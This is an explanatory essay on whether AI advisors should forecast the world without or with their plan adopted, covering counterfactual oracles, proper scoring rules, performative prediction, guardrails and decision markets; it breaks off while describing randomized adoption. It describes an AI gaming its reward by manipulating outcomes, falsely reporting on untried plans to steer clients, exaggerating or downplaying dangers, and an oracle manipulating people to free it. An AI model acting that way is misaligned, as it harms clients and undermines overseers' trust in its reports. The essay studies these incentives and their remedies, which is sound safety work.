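# Whether counterfactual forecasting blinds an AI advisor to the consequences of its own advice

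## An advisor, its plan and the two worlds it could forecast

An AI advisor proposes plans and forecasts their results, while people decide and act. An investment fund might ask one which bonds to sell, or a hospital might ask which treatment to offer. The advisor's builders have to decide what it forecasts. *Adoption* means that people carry out the plan, whether one client or thousands. A *no-adoption forecast* describes the world in which nobody carries out the plan. It is a form of counterfactual forecasting, since it describes events that will not happen if people take the advice. A *conditional forecast* describes the world in which people carry out the plan.

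For many plans, the choice of forecast hardly matters. An app can send one driver down a quiet back road without changing the traffic there, but if it sends ten thousand, the road jams. Harm that occurs only because people follow the advice is an *adoption harm*. A no-adoption forecast misses the jam because it describes a world in which the road stays quiet. A conditional forecast can show the jam, but an advisor scored in a world its own advice helped to make may score better by pushing that world somewhere easy to predict. The choice is pressing now because people have good reason to act on AI forecasts. In summer 2026, a team of ten professionals beat a team of the ten best AI forecasters by only 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, according to Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026).

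### Three probabilities that are easy to confuse

Let Y be the outcome of interest, such as a company's failure. The notation do(...), from the computer scientist Judea Pearl's work on causation, marks an intervention, in which someone sets a variable from outside. *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) uses causal graphs to study AI systems. In these graphs, an intervention on a variable changes whatever is downstream of it but not its causes. We can use this notation to distinguish three quantities.

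- P(Y | do(no adoption)) is the chance of Y if something prevents people from carrying out the plan.
- P(Y | do(adoption)) is the chance of Y if something brings it about that they carry out the plan.
- P(Y | adoption) is the chance of Y given the news that they carried it out, for whatever reasons they had.

The last two look alike but can differ widely. Suppose an advisor recommends the same cost-cutting plan to many companies, and the plan has no effect. Half the companies are short of cash. Of these, 90% adopt the plan and 20% fail within the year, whether or not they adopt it. Of the healthy half, 10% adopt it and 2% fail, again whether or not they adopt it. The overall failure rate would be 11% whether every company were forced to adopt the plan or forbidden to. But among the companies that chose the plan, 18.2% fail, compared with 3.8% of those that declined it. Because troubled companies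 adopt the plan more often, it looks as if the plan multiplies the risk of failure nearly fivefold.

A bank that hears one of its borrowers has adopted the plan should use the 18.2%, because the news is a bad sign about the borrower, but a company deciding whether to adopt should ignore that figure. An advisor's conditional forecast ought to give P(Y | do(adoption)), but the records of what happened after people followed past advice supply P(Y | adoption). The two probabilities are equal if a lottery decides who adopts, or if the forecaster correctly adjusts for everything that drives both adoption and the outcome.

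### How to grade a forecast so that honesty pays

A *proper scoring rule* grades probability forecasts so that an honest forecast has the best expected score. The best-known example is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. If a forecaster announces probability p, the score is (p − y)², where y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

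Suppose the forecaster believes the true probability is q. The expected loss from announcing p is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The term (p − q)² is the expected loss a forecaster adds by announcing a probability q that differs from their belief p. It is zero when p = q, so an honest forecaster expects to lose only p(1 − p), which is 0.25 for a coin toss, 0.09 for an event with a probability of 90%, and zero for a certainty. Someone who believes 70% and says 70% expects to lose 0.21, and saying 90% to look bold raises the expected loss by 0.04. The same logic applies to prices and other numbers, where the forecast with the lowest expected squared error is the mean.

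The proof assumes that q stays the same whatever p the forecaster picks. That is true of rain, but not of a price that traders will move once they hear the forecast. In that case, the proof doesn't show that honesty is the forecaster's best strategy.

### From "tool AI" to the counterfactual oracle

The question of what an advisor should forecast grew out of an older argument about whether an AI that only advises is safer than one that acts. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argued for the advisor in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), a critique of the research group now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An "agent" AI works out which action would maximize some quantity and then executes it. A "tool" AI does the same calculation but displays the action, its likely effects and the alternatives for a person to use or discard.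 Karnofsky's model for a tool was Google Maps, which he argued gains nothing from the driver's choice of route and so has no reason to deceive anyone.

The idea appeared earlier in an email exchange between Karnofsky and Jaan Tallinn, a programmer and supporter of the institute (Karnofsky and Tallinn, 2011). Karnofsky sketched the program in a few lines of code. It goes through every possible action, calls a prediction function to find the outcome of each, scores the outcomes by what the user wants and reports the action that scores highest. The original tool AI therefore made conditional forecasts, rating each plan as if someone would carry it out. When asked which part of the sketch was worrying, Tallinn picked the prediction function.

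A reader who commented on *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of the passage, identified one reason, which is that the sketch doesn't specify which of three forecasts the function makes. The function might assume that people implement the action, which gives P(Y | do(adoption)). It might assume only that the program prints the action, which leaves open whether anyone follows it. Or it might also treat people taking the action as evidence about the world, which gives P(Y | adoption).

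Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied in 2012 that "just make suggestions" sounds safe in English, but someone still has to specify mathematically what the program maximizes when it chooses what to show. If it maximizes how good the final result is, a false explanation that leads the user to a good result scores well. If it maximizes how accurate the user's resulting beliefs are, a bleak prediction can score well by driving the user to make it true.

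In *Tools versus agents* (2012), Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that if an AI can tell that people will never follow a certain plan, nothing constrains how it describes that plan, because the description will never be tested. And if the AI revises its list of plans based on how it predicts readers will react, the only list it would not revise further might contain a single plan so seductive that readers feel compelled to take it. Armstrong raised this as a possibility to keep in mind and had no proof that it would happen. He ended the post by saying he preferred an "oracle", an AI confined to answering questions.

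Oracles have the same problem in a purer form. Everitt and colleagues describe a respected system that predicts a company will go bankrupt within a week. Investors lose confidence, and the company goes bankrupt because of the prediction. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future dangers usually hopes for the reverse, a warning that proves false because people heeded it. A system rewarded for being right has no incentive to prefer such a warning.

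### Training on forecasts that nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, proposed a remedy, the *counterfactual oracle*. They assumed the worst about the system, treating it as arbitrarily intelligent and supposing that at least one of its possible answers would manipulate people into setting it free. The remedy is to make sure that no answer can both reach people and earn a reward. One round of training goes like this:

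1. Someone asks about a quantity F that a machine can later check, such as a share price in three months.
2. The system writes down a forecast, o.
3. A random draw decides whether to withhold the forecast. The chance of this is small.
4. If the draw withholds it, nobody ever reads it. An automatic grader stores the forecast, waits for the true value of F, and rewards the system by a proper scoring rule.
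5. If the draw releases it, the system gets a reward of zero and shuts down. Only then do people read the forecast.

Armstrong and O'Rourke call the withholding an "erasure event"; *withheld forecast* is the plainer term. The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where S is the scoring rule and I equals 1 for a withheld forecast and 0 for a released one. Only withheld forecasts earn a reward, so the best answer is the mean of F given that nobody reads the forecast. That mean cannot depend on o, because a forecast can't influence people who haven't read it. The setup therefore guarantees the condition that the Brier proof needs, a probability that does not change with the forecast. Since the system writes its answer before the draw that decides whether to withhold it, the answers people do read are also forecasts of the world in which nobody read them.

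Everitt and colleagues describe the same scheme as a biased coin toss that puts the system in either "read mode" or "reward mode". In read mode the answer affects the world but the reward is fixed, while in reward mode the reward depends on the world but the answer cannot affect it. The system therefore never has both an incentive to influence events and the ability to do so.

Armstrong and O'Rourke tested such training in a small experiment. They had a simple neural network, with one hidden layer of 128 units, predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If the forecast was withheld, company number i earned 26 − i. If the forecast was public, the company earned 70% of that figure plus 60% of the network's prediction, so a company that would have made 6, and was predicted to make 6, made 7.8. The network was graded only on withheld forecasts, and its error on those fell to zero. Its error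 on public forecasts could not fall to zero as well, because a perfect forecast of the profit a company earns when the forecast is withheld falls short of its public profit by 30% of the forecast. Across the 26 companies, that gives a mean squared error of about 19.

The system also learns slowly, because it learns only from withheld forecasts. If one forecast in a hundred is withheld, a hundred questions give it one forecast to learn from. Users must also avoid taking a question to a second system when the first system's answer is withheld. If they read the second system's answer, the first system's best forecast is for a world in which people act on that answer. A forecast can then influence the outcome again, which withholding was meant to prevent.

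### An unread forecast is different from an unused plan

When a system forecasts a share price, the forecast is its only output, so sealing it removes all of the system's influence. An advisor produces both a plan and a forecast of what the plan will do, and one can be sealed without the other. "Nobody reads the forecast" and "nobody carries out the plan" are therefore separate conditions.

Armstrong and O'Rourke touch on this with a medical example. An oracle asked whether a treatment will work gives a useful answer only if, whenever the draw withholds that answer, someone still tries the treatment and the grader learns the result. The system then learns to predict what happens to treated patients. If doctors choose which patients to treat in the withheld cases, the grades reflect P(Y | adoption), which is affected by the doctors' private reasons for choosing them, whereas choosing patients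 by lottery makes the grades reflect P(Y | do(adoption)).

If the plan is sealed along with the forecast, clients can't follow it, and unless they happen to choose the same plan themselves, the grader observes a world without adoption. Training on those cases teaches the advisor to forecast what happens without adoption. The opposite mismatch can also occur, when people read the forecast but reject the plan. A published prediction that a bank is about to fail can start a run on it even if no depositor does what the advisor proposed.

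So an advisor called a "counterfactual oracle" could describe either world, depending on what its builders decide happens to the plan in the rounds where the forecast stays hidden. The dispute about blindness concerns the version in which the plan is not adopted in those rounds.

### A bond, a hundred funds and a dealer

Suppose a bond trades at 100, and a coming rise in interest rates will lower its price to 95 whatever the advisor's clients do. The clients are 100 funds of equal size, each holding the same amount of the bond, and the advisor tells them all to sell.

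Each fund that sells lowers the price by a further 0.2, on top of the fall to 95. There is also a dealer, a firm that buys bonds from sellers and holds them until it finds other buyers. The dealer is not a client and receives no advice. It can absorb moderate losses on the bonds it holds, but it fails if selling takes the price below 85.

Adoption here means that the funds sell as told. The advisor forecasts the bond's price after any selling and whether the dealer survives. In real markets, the effect of a sale depends on its speed and on who is buying, but the fixed 0.2 makes the arithmetic easy to follow.

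## The case that a no-adoption forecast cannot warn of the plan's own harms

Before telling the 100 funds to sell, the advisor forecasts that if none of them sell, the bond will fall to 95 and the dealer will survive. Both forecasts are correct about that case. Then all the funds sell, and the dealer fails.

The objection to relying on such forecasts has four premises:

1. Whether a plan is any good depends on what happens if people follow it.
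2. A no-adoption forecast describes a world in which nobody follows it.
3. Some harms occur only because people follow the plan.
4. Nothing else in the advisor reports those harms.

If all four premises are true, the advisor cannot warn anyone of the harms its own plan will cause.

### The bond with 0, 1, 50, 76 and 100 sellers

The funds sell before interest rates rise, while the bond still trades near 100. After m sales the price is 100 − 0.2m, so the first seller gets almost 100, the last gets the least, and the average is 100 − 0.1m. The plan pays off if that average is above 95, which is what each fund ends up with if nobody sells. The dealer is in danger only while the selling lasts, because afterwards it passes the bonds on to other buyers.

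| Funds that sell | No-adoption forecast | Average sale price | Average gain over 95 | Price when selling ends | Dealer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95 | none | none | 100 | survives |
| 1 | 95 | 99.9 | 4.9 | 99.8 | survives |
| 50 | 95 | 95 | 0 | 90 | survives |
| 76 | 95 | 92.4 | −2.6 | 84.8 | fails |
| 100 | 95 | 90 | −5 | 80 | fails |

A fund that sells alone does very well. The sellers' combined gain, m(5 − 0.1m), is largest with 25 sellers and falls to zero at 50. From 51 to 75 sellers, the clients lose money on average but the dealer survives. The 76th sale takes the price below 85, and the dealer fails. A fund can't protect itself by ignoring the advice, because if the other 99 sell, it still owns a bond whose price they have pushed down.

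The no-adoption forecast is correctly 95 in every row, because the price if nobody sells doesn't depend on how many funds actually sell. A more capable advisor with better data would give the same number. A no-adoption forecast would miss a plan's benefits for the same reason. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's experiment with 26 fictional companies, the public forecasts were too low because publishing them raised profits.

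### Whether the forecast has to leave the plan out

A plan's merit almost certainly depends on what happens if people follow it, since a fund deciding whether to sell needs to know what it will get if it sells. It is less certain that the forecast has to describe a world without the plan, because people can still carry out the plan when nobody reads the forecast, as with the medical treatment.

Armstrong's *Contest* (2019), which offered $1,000 for good questions to ask an oracle, includes another such case. A funder wants to know which of a million research projects to support. The funder commits in advance to picking two teams at random, funding both for a year and comparing the results if the draw withholds the oracle's answer. They then ask the oracle which team would most consistently beat a randomly chosen rival. A project that goes badly once funded would therefore get a poor forecast.

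This is harder with the bond. If the builders try the plan on one fund at a time, the advisor learns that the price after one sale is 99.8, and the plan looks excellent. To learn the price after 100 sales, it needs all the funds to sell together in a round where nobody has read the forecast. Those sales would make the dealer fail, which the experiment was meant to prevent.

### Three routes from a plan to a harm

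One example is enough to show that some harms occur only if a plan is adopted, and it need not show how large such harms are in practice. But these harms arise in different ways, and a method that reveals one kind may miss another.

Some harms come directly from the plan. A doctor follows an advisor's recommendation and gives a patient a drug that clears an infection but damages the kidneys. A forecast for the untreated patient includes the infection but not the kidney damage. This harm can occur even if only one patient takes the drug, so an ordinary trial can find it.

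Other harms occur because many clients act alike, like the traffic jam on a recommended road. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of research on predictions that change what they predict, also gives this example. A small trial would mislead here, because the first few drivers do get home sooner. To forecast this harm, the advisor has to know how many people will follow the advice, including clients of other advisors that recommend the same thing.

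Rivals and regulators can also cause harm by responding to the plan. Suppose a regulator suspends trading in the bond when its price reaches 90. The first 50 funds sell at an average of 95, no better than if nobody had sold, and the other 50 cannot sell at all. Or suppose a hedge fund that isn't a client works out that 100 funds are about to sell, and sells first. These harms are probably the hardest to forecast, because the people responsible are not following the advice and may respond differently once they have seen the plan a few times.

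A no-adoption forecast leaves out all of these harms.

### Why no calculation can recover the missing harm

Perhaps a good enough analyst could work out the harm from the no-adoption forecasts, given enough of them. A short proof rules this out.

Let Y stand for everything people care about, such as the bond's price and the dealer's survival. F₀ is the forecast P(Y | do(no adoption)), and F₁ is P(Y | do(adoption)). Suppose the advisor gets F₀ exactly right for every variable. The analyst wants a rule W that takes F₀ as input and gives the probability that the dealer fails if all the funds sell.

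We can compare two worlds. In the first, each sale lowers the bond's price by 0.2, as before. In the second, some large pension funds would buy the bond at slightly below the market price, so each sale lowers it by only 0.01. If nobody sells, the funds' willingness to buy has no effect. The bond then falls to 95 and the dealer survives in both worlds, and we can suppose that every other variable matches too. F₀ is therefore the same in both.

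If all 100 funds sell in the first world, the price falls to 80 and the dealer fails. If they all sell in the second, the price falls to 99, the dealer survives, and the funds sell at an average of 99.5, which is 4.5 better than holding on. W has the same input in both worlds, so it must give the same probability, r, although the right answer is 1 in the first world and 0 in the second. The Brier losses, (1 − r)² and r², add up to at least 0.5 whatever r is, so at least one of them is 0.25 or more, and W can't guarantee a smaller loss than a forecaster who always answers 50%.

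The argument also applies beyond bonds. For any F₀, we can describe two worlds that share it but differ completely in how people and markets react to the plan. No calculation from F₀ alone, however sophisticated, can distinguish them.

The proof does not show that the harm is unknowable. Suppose a big insurer sometimes sells large amounts of the same bond for its own reasons. The no-adoption forecasts would then include the effect of those sales on the price, and an analyst could guess that sales by the 100 funds would have a similar effect. That guess is sensible, but it relies on the extra assumption that the market treats both kinds of sale alike. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) explicitly makes an assumption of this kind, that every future variable in its system's model of the world shares its causal mechanism with some past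 variable. A warning about the plan has to come from an assumption like that, or from experience of people following such plans.

### "The wrong world"

In *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory*, Heitzig (2026) objects to forecasts made on the assumption that they will have no effect. Suppose someone asks how likely an event is, assuming they never learn the answer. Reading the answer makes that assumption false, as they knew it would when they asked. If the outcome depends on what they come to believe, Heitzig argues, the answer "describes the wrong world".

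Heitzig's main example is a founder who asks an oracle how likely their startup is to succeed. Investors will see the answer too, and it will affect how much money the startup raises and how hard everyone works. In the numerical version, the startup has a 40% chance of success if the oracle declines to answer. If the oracle announces 40%, the chance drops to about 31%, so announcing the forecast makes it wrong.

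This objection concerns reading a forecast, whereas the four premises concern following a plan. It carries over to an advisor because following the plan is the main thing people do differently after reading its advice. The objection applies only when the answer can affect the outcome, so it does not apply to questions like whether it will rain tomorrow. Heitzig proposes that oracles report a set of probabilities instead of a single number, but does not want to stop them from influencing people, who consult them in order to be influenced.

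Armstrong had already conceded the basic point about the counterfactual oracle. In *Contest*, he warned that its answer might not mean anything real to its users, because it is "about another world, that we don't inhabit".

Heitzig attributes the practice of asking only counterfactual questions partly to Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, an overview of a system meant to predict events without having goals of its own. But Fornasiere and colleagues instead ask the system how likely an event would be if the system gave the answer q, and repeat this for different values of q, so the forecast includes the effect of the answer. They also warn that a system which ignores its own influence risks systematic error.

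*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), an earlier proposal for the same system by Yoshua Bengio and others, includes the version Heitzig criticises. In that version, users can ask for the probability of a future event assuming that the AI's output does not affect reality, for instance because someone deletes it immediately.

One critic responded online that this would make the predictions less accurate. The system is built largely so that people will use its predictions, and using them has effects, but the system could describe only a world without it. The critic also pointed out a subtler difference, which is that without the system, its electricity and chips would go to other uses and its scientists would do other work, affecting the economy and even the weather.

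How much the subtler difference matters depends on the wording of the question. If the user assumes only that someone deletes the answer, the machine still exists and uses electricity. The forecast omits those side effects only if the user assumes that the machine was never there, and for most questions they would be tiny compared with the effects of 100 funds selling a bond. The critic's main and stronger complaint is that the forecast will be wrong about the actual world whenever people act on it in a way that changes the outcome.

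### Designs that add a separate check for harm

Inaccuracy alone does not show that the advisor can't warn people, because another part of the system might. Armstrong and O'Rourke's original counterfactual oracle has no such part, since nothing in it estimates what will happen once people read an honest answer. If no one carries out the plan in the withheld rounds, all four premises hold for that oracle.

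The critic's complaints do not all hold for the system in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which runs a second copy of the AI to assess whether revealing the first copy's answer might cause harm. The second copy leaves the first forecast unchanged, so the complaint about accuracy still applies. But the system as a whole can warn about harms from adopting the plan, provided the second copy forecasts them well.

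Bengio and colleagues develop this into a *guardrail*. It estimates the odds of a specified harm if the system releases an answer and if it withholds it, and blocks the answer if releasing it would raise the odds by more than a set amount. In the bond example, the harm might be the dealer's failure. An instruction to all 100 funds to sell would then be blocked, even though the no-adoption forecast of 95 is correct.

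The check can still miss a harm that builds up gradually. Suppose the funds consult the advisor one at a time. If the guardrail evaluates each answer on its own, it estimates that one more sale lowers the price by 0.2 and allows all 100 answers. If it also uses the earlier answers, it can predict the 76th sale. In the design by Bengio and colleagues, the record of past answers is an optional input, and they acknowledge that many individually acceptable answers could add up to a larger harm. They also assume that withholding an answer is the cautious choice, but it might not be if the answer is a warning.

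So the four-premise argument succeeds against an advisor that makes only no-adoption forecasts. If the advisor also has a second check, the argument shows only that any warning about the plan's own harms has to come from that check.

### A plan's effect is a difference between two forecasts

Even if a no-adoption forecast can't reveal a plan's harms, people need it to judge the plan. The effect of a plan on a price is

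E(price | do(adoption)) − E(price | do(no adoption)),

where E is the expected value. When 76 funds sell at an average of 92.4, they lose 2.6 each, because they would have had 95 if nobody had sold. If the rise in interest rates were going to take the bond down to 90, the same sales at the same price would be a gain of 2.4 each. A conditional forecast of 92.4 fits both cases, and so does not tell the funds whether to be pleased.

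The proof about the two worlds also works in reverse. Two worlds can share every conditional forecast and still differ in what happens if nobody follows the plan. An advisor that made only conditional forecasts might therefore blame a plan for a disaster that was coming anyway, or credit it with a recovery that would have happened regardless. The guardrail avoids this error by making one forecast for releasing the answer and another for withholding it.

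This is a good reason to keep no-adoption forecasts, but not to rely on them alone. Some decisions don't need them. A client who refuses to take part in anything that ruins the dealer needs to know only whether the dealer will fail if the funds sell. And an advisor that can forecast the results of any plan can treat "do nothing" as one of the plans, so its forecasts can include the no-adoption one.

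### Dangers that a warning would avert

No-adoption forecasts work best when the danger comes from outside the plan and people can prevent it. Suppose the police ask an advisor how likely an attack on a power station is this month. The chance is 80% if they do nothing and 5% if they double the guard. They will double the guard if the advisor gives any figure of 20% or more.

This case has no *self-consistent forecast*, meaning one that is still correct after people have heard it and acted on it. If the advisor announces 20% or more, the police double the guard and the chance falls to 5%. If it announces anything lower, they leave the station as it is and the chance is 80%. An advisor required to give a self-consistent forecast therefore couldn't report any figure.

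The no-adoption forecast is 80%, and the police need to hear it. It correctly answers what would happen if they did nothing, even though it may look like a false alarm if they act on it and no attack comes. Doctors likewise predict a patient's chance of having a condition partly so that they can prevent it, as *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes.

Even here, the police also need a conditional forecast to learn that doubling the guard would work. If doubling the guard cut the chance only from 80% to 75%, the warning would be just as true, but the extra guards might do more good elsewhere.

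The same event can involve both kinds of danger. A forecast of how many people a hurricane will kill if everyone stays home gives a city a reason to evacuate, but it leaves out the people who will die on the roads if everyone leaves at once. In the bond example, the forecast of 95 is an accurate warning about the outside danger, the rise in interest rates, but it doesn't account for the dealer's failure, which is a harm of the plan.

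A counterfactual oracle also cannot warn of some dangers that its advice does not cause. One entry in Armstrong's contest, "Plagiarize the future", proposed asking the oracle to predict the articles in a future newspaper as they would appear if nobody saw its answer. Readers could then learn of disasters and try to prevent them. The entrant warned that the oracle could not predict a disaster bad enough to disable it or the system that trains it, and so might give people a false sense of security.

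The problem arises because the oracle receives a reward only if the automatic grader is still running when the outcome is known. If a successful attack on the power station would also cut off the grader's electricity, a correct forecast of that attack would never receive a reward, and the oracle would learn to leave such attacks out. It could still learn to predict failed attacks, because the grader keeps running after those. Users who know this could treat a forecast of a failed attack as a warning that a successful one is possible.

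## The case that conditional forecasts reward steering what people adopt

An advisor giving honest conditional forecasts would have warned the 100 funds that if they all sold, the bond would fall to 80 and the dealer would fail. The objection to conditional forecasts is that an advisor may score better by giving dishonest ones.

Scoring an advisor on its forecasts creates two incentives. The *incentive over outcomes* is to make events easier to predict. The *incentive over adoption* is to get people to choose the plan whose result is easiest to predict, because nobody can grade a forecast for a plan that people turn down. A remedy for one incentive can leave the other in place.

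### Predictable outcomes earn better scores

Even an honest forecaster expects a worse Brier score on a coin toss than on a near certainty. A forecaster whose words affect the outcome can improve its expected score by making an uncertain outcome nearly certain. According to Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), every strictly proper scoring rule, meaning one that gives the best expected score only for honest forecasts, gives higher expected scores when the true probabilities are more extreme. Switching to another such rule therefore doesn't remove the incentive to influence the outcome.

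Suppose nobody knows exactly how far each sale lowers the bond's price, and sales by 75 funds would leave the dealer with an even chance of surviving. An honest forecast for that plan has an expected loss of 0.25. If all 100 funds sell, the dealer is certain to fail, and an advisor that predicts this has a loss of zero. Its loss would also be zero if no fund sold and it correctly predicted that the dealer was certain to survive. The Brier score rewards certainty whether the outcome is good or bad.

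In *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, Rubi Hudson and Johannes Treutlein describe a trusted oracle that predicts share prices. If it predicts a rise, people buy and the price rises, and if it predicts a fall, they sell and the price falls. Either forecast would come true, so accuracy alone doesn't determine which one the oracle gives. If it picks the one with the better expected score, it will choose whichever leaves less uncertainty. Hudson and Treutlein add that because life is fairly chaotic, the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead or controlled by a hostile AI. Only an extremely powerful system could bring about such a world, but much weaker ones could move a share price.

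*Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) sets aside one form of the problem by assuming that a predictor is *myopic*, meaning that it makes each prediction as good as it can and never gives a poor answer now to make later questions easier. Such a predictor would not turn the world into a supercomputer to improve its future forecasts. But this kind of myopia doesn't help with the share price, where a single forecast improves its own score.

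### How much a forecaster gains by exaggerating

Let p be the probability the forecaster announces and q the true probability once people have heard it. The expected Brier loss, multiplied out, is p² − 2pq + q. Let s be the rate at which q rises as p rises. Unless the best forecast is 0 or 1, the loss is smallest where its derivative is zero, which gives

p − q = s(p − ½).

If the forecast has no influence, s is zero and the best forecast is the honest one, p = q. Otherwise, the best forecast is honest only if it is exactly 50%.

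Suppose a company's chance of failing is 52.5% plus a quarter of whatever chance the forecaster announces. The only self-consistent forecast is 70%, with an expected loss of 0.21. If the forecaster announces 80%, the true chance rises to 72.5% and the expected loss falls to 0.205, the lowest possible. The forecaster has then overstated the danger by 7.5 percentage points and made the company 2.5 points more likely to fail than if it had announced 70%.

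Warnings that people heed have the opposite effect. Suppose the chance of an accident is 87.5% minus a quarter of the announced chance, because people take more care when they hear a higher figure. The self-consistent forecast is again 70%, but the best-scoring one is about 67%. People then take slightly less care, and the true chance rises to about 71%. So an advisor graded this way would have a reason to play down dangers that people could prevent.

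The gains are larger when a forecast has more influence. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers use the forecast to decide whether to withdraw their money, so the true chance is

q = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

There are three self-consistent forecasts, 10%, 60% and 90%. The table shows their Brier losses and those of three other forecasts.

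| Announced chance of a run | True chance after the announcement | Expected Brier loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.1% | 0.081 |
| 3% | 8.2% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 94.6% | 0.054 |

The AI scores best by announcing that a bank run is certain, which makes one very likely. If it had announced a 10% chance, the forecast would have been exactly right and the bank would probably have survived.

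### How common such errors are

Chan had already shown in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that proper scoring rules can reward experts for manipulating the world. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there is a situation with exactly one self-consistent forecast, between 0 and 1, in which some other forecast scores better. This can happen even when people respond only weakly to the forecast. If the response varies smoothly and at random, the best-scoring forecast is almost never self-consistent, unless it puts a probability of 0 on some outcome.

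They also proved limits on the error. With two outcomes and the Brier score, the best-scoring forecast differs from the true chance by at most half of s, where s is now the most the true chance can move for each point the forecast moves. If a ten-point change in the forecast moves the true chance by at most one point, the best-scoring forecast is at most five points off.

A scoring rule can be designed to make the error as small as desired, but only for questions with two possible answers. Even then, its penalties have to vary enormously. It might penalize a mistake near 67% thousands of times as heavily as the same mistake near 50%, and an AI trained with it may learn little about the cases where penalties are small. With three or more possible answers, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error below a certain minimum, which rises with the forecast's influence.

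Oesterheld and colleagues then simulated 948 worlds, each with five possible outcomes whose true probabilities depended on the announced ones. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.100 away from the true probabilities and 0.152 away from the self-consistent forecast. Shifting about seven percentage points from one outcome to another produces a distance of 0.1. In a quarter of the worlds, the distance from the true probabilities was above 0.138. The worlds were random tables of numbers, so the averages don't estimate errors in real markets, but they show that sizeable errors don't require a carefully chosen example.

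### What naming the plan fixes

A conditional forecast removes part of this incentive. In the power station example, no forecast of an attack could be self-consistent, because any figure the police heard changed what they did. But an advisor can tell them that the chance is 80% with the usual guard and 5% with a double guard, and both figures stay correct whatever the police do next.

In *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions*, Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2025) call this property *forecast-invariance*, meaning that once people have settled on a plan, announcing the forecast does not further affect the outcome. They prove that if we know only which variables can affect which others, forecast-invariance is the condition that guarantees a correct forecast exists.

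The condition fails if the forecast affects the outcome in some other way. Suppose the advisor publishes its forecast that the dealer will fail if all the funds sell, and banks then refuse to lend to the dealer. The dealer's chance of failing now depends on the published forecast as well as on how many funds sell, so the advisor again has an incentive to influence the outcome. If only the client sees the forecast and uses it only to choose a plan, that incentive disappears, but the advisor still has an incentive to influence which plan the client adopts.

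### Two plans and a forecast that nobody grades

Suppose a client can carry out plan A, which has a 60% chance of success, or plan B, which has a 10% chance. The client asks an advisor for a forecast of each and adopts the plan with the higher forecast. If the advisor is honest, the client adopts A, and the advisor's expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

The advisor could instead report 5% for A and 10% for B. The client then adopts B, and the expected loss is only 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The false report about A adds no loss, because nobody finds out what would have happened under A. The client's chance of success falls from 60% to 10%.

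The advisor's track record would not reveal this, because all the false figures concern plans that nobody tried. Across many such cases, about 10% of the plans that clients adopt would succeed, as forecast.

The incentive does not always favour the worse plan. If A had a 90% chance of success and B a 40% chance, honesty would lead to a loss of 0.09, and steering the client to B would raise it to 0.24. When each plan can only succeed or fail, this kind of false report reduces the loss only if the worse plan is more likely to fail than the better one is to succeed, which means their chances of success add up to less than 100%. Clients are therefore most exposed when even their best option is unlikely to succeed or only slightly more likely to succeed than fail.

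The same incentive exists when the options are not success and failure. Boeken and colleagues imagine a forecaster that finds traffic hard to predict on Route A and easy on Route B. It falsely predicts a terrible jam on Route A, so every driver takes Route B, and its forecast for Route B is right.

The grading rule must also set a score for when the client rejects a plan. Suppose a client will adopt a plan only if the advisor gives it at least a 50% chance of success. If the advisor receives the Brier loss as a penalty when the client adopts the plan, and no penalty otherwise, it does best by forecasting below 50% for every plan. If it instead earns one point minus the Brier loss when the client adopts, and nothing otherwise, it does best by forecasting at least 50% for every plan. For a plan with a 30% chance of success, an honest forecast earns nothing, while a forecast of 50% gets the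 plan adopted and earns an expected 0.75 points. Adding a point to every score wouldn't change a rain forecaster's incentives, because every rain forecast is graded.

### What decision markets have shown

Economists and computer scientists know this problem from *decision markets*, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed in 1999. In a prediction market, people bet on what will happen, and the price of a bet serves as a forecast. A decision market has one such market for each possible action. The decision maker compares the prices, picks an action and cancels the bets in the other markets.

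Chen, Kash and colleagues (2011), in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, describe a manager choosing between two software developers. The markets give developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. Each expert earns money for improving on the previous forecast, and one expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If this expert is honest, the manager hires B, and the expert earns nothing because B's forecast was already right. If the expert pretends that B is incompetent, the manager hires A, and the expert can expect to earn money for improving A's forecast.

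*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) calls always choosing the action with the highest forecast the "MAX rule" and notes that it can reward false reports whatever scoring rule the market uses. The computer scientists Othman and Sandholm showed this in 2010, and Chen and colleagues extended the result to any market in which some action has no chance of being chosen.

In their proof, the decision maker is certain not to choose a particular action, and two experts agree about everything except that action. Since nobody will observe its result, both experts expect the same score from any given report, so the same report is best for both. That report can't be honest for both, because they disagree about the action. With only one expert, some decision rules escape the requirement that every action have some chance of being chosen, but only for a negligible share of the forecasts the expert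 could make.

### Adopting every plan some of the time

The remedy is to give every plan some chance of adoption, however good or bad its forecast, and to divide the score by that chance. If the client adopts plan a with probability d, and S is the ordinary score for the forecast, the plan contributes

d × (S ÷ d) = S

to the advisor's expected score. The d cancels, so the advisor expects the same total as if the client could try every plan and grade every forecast. Steering the client no longer helps.

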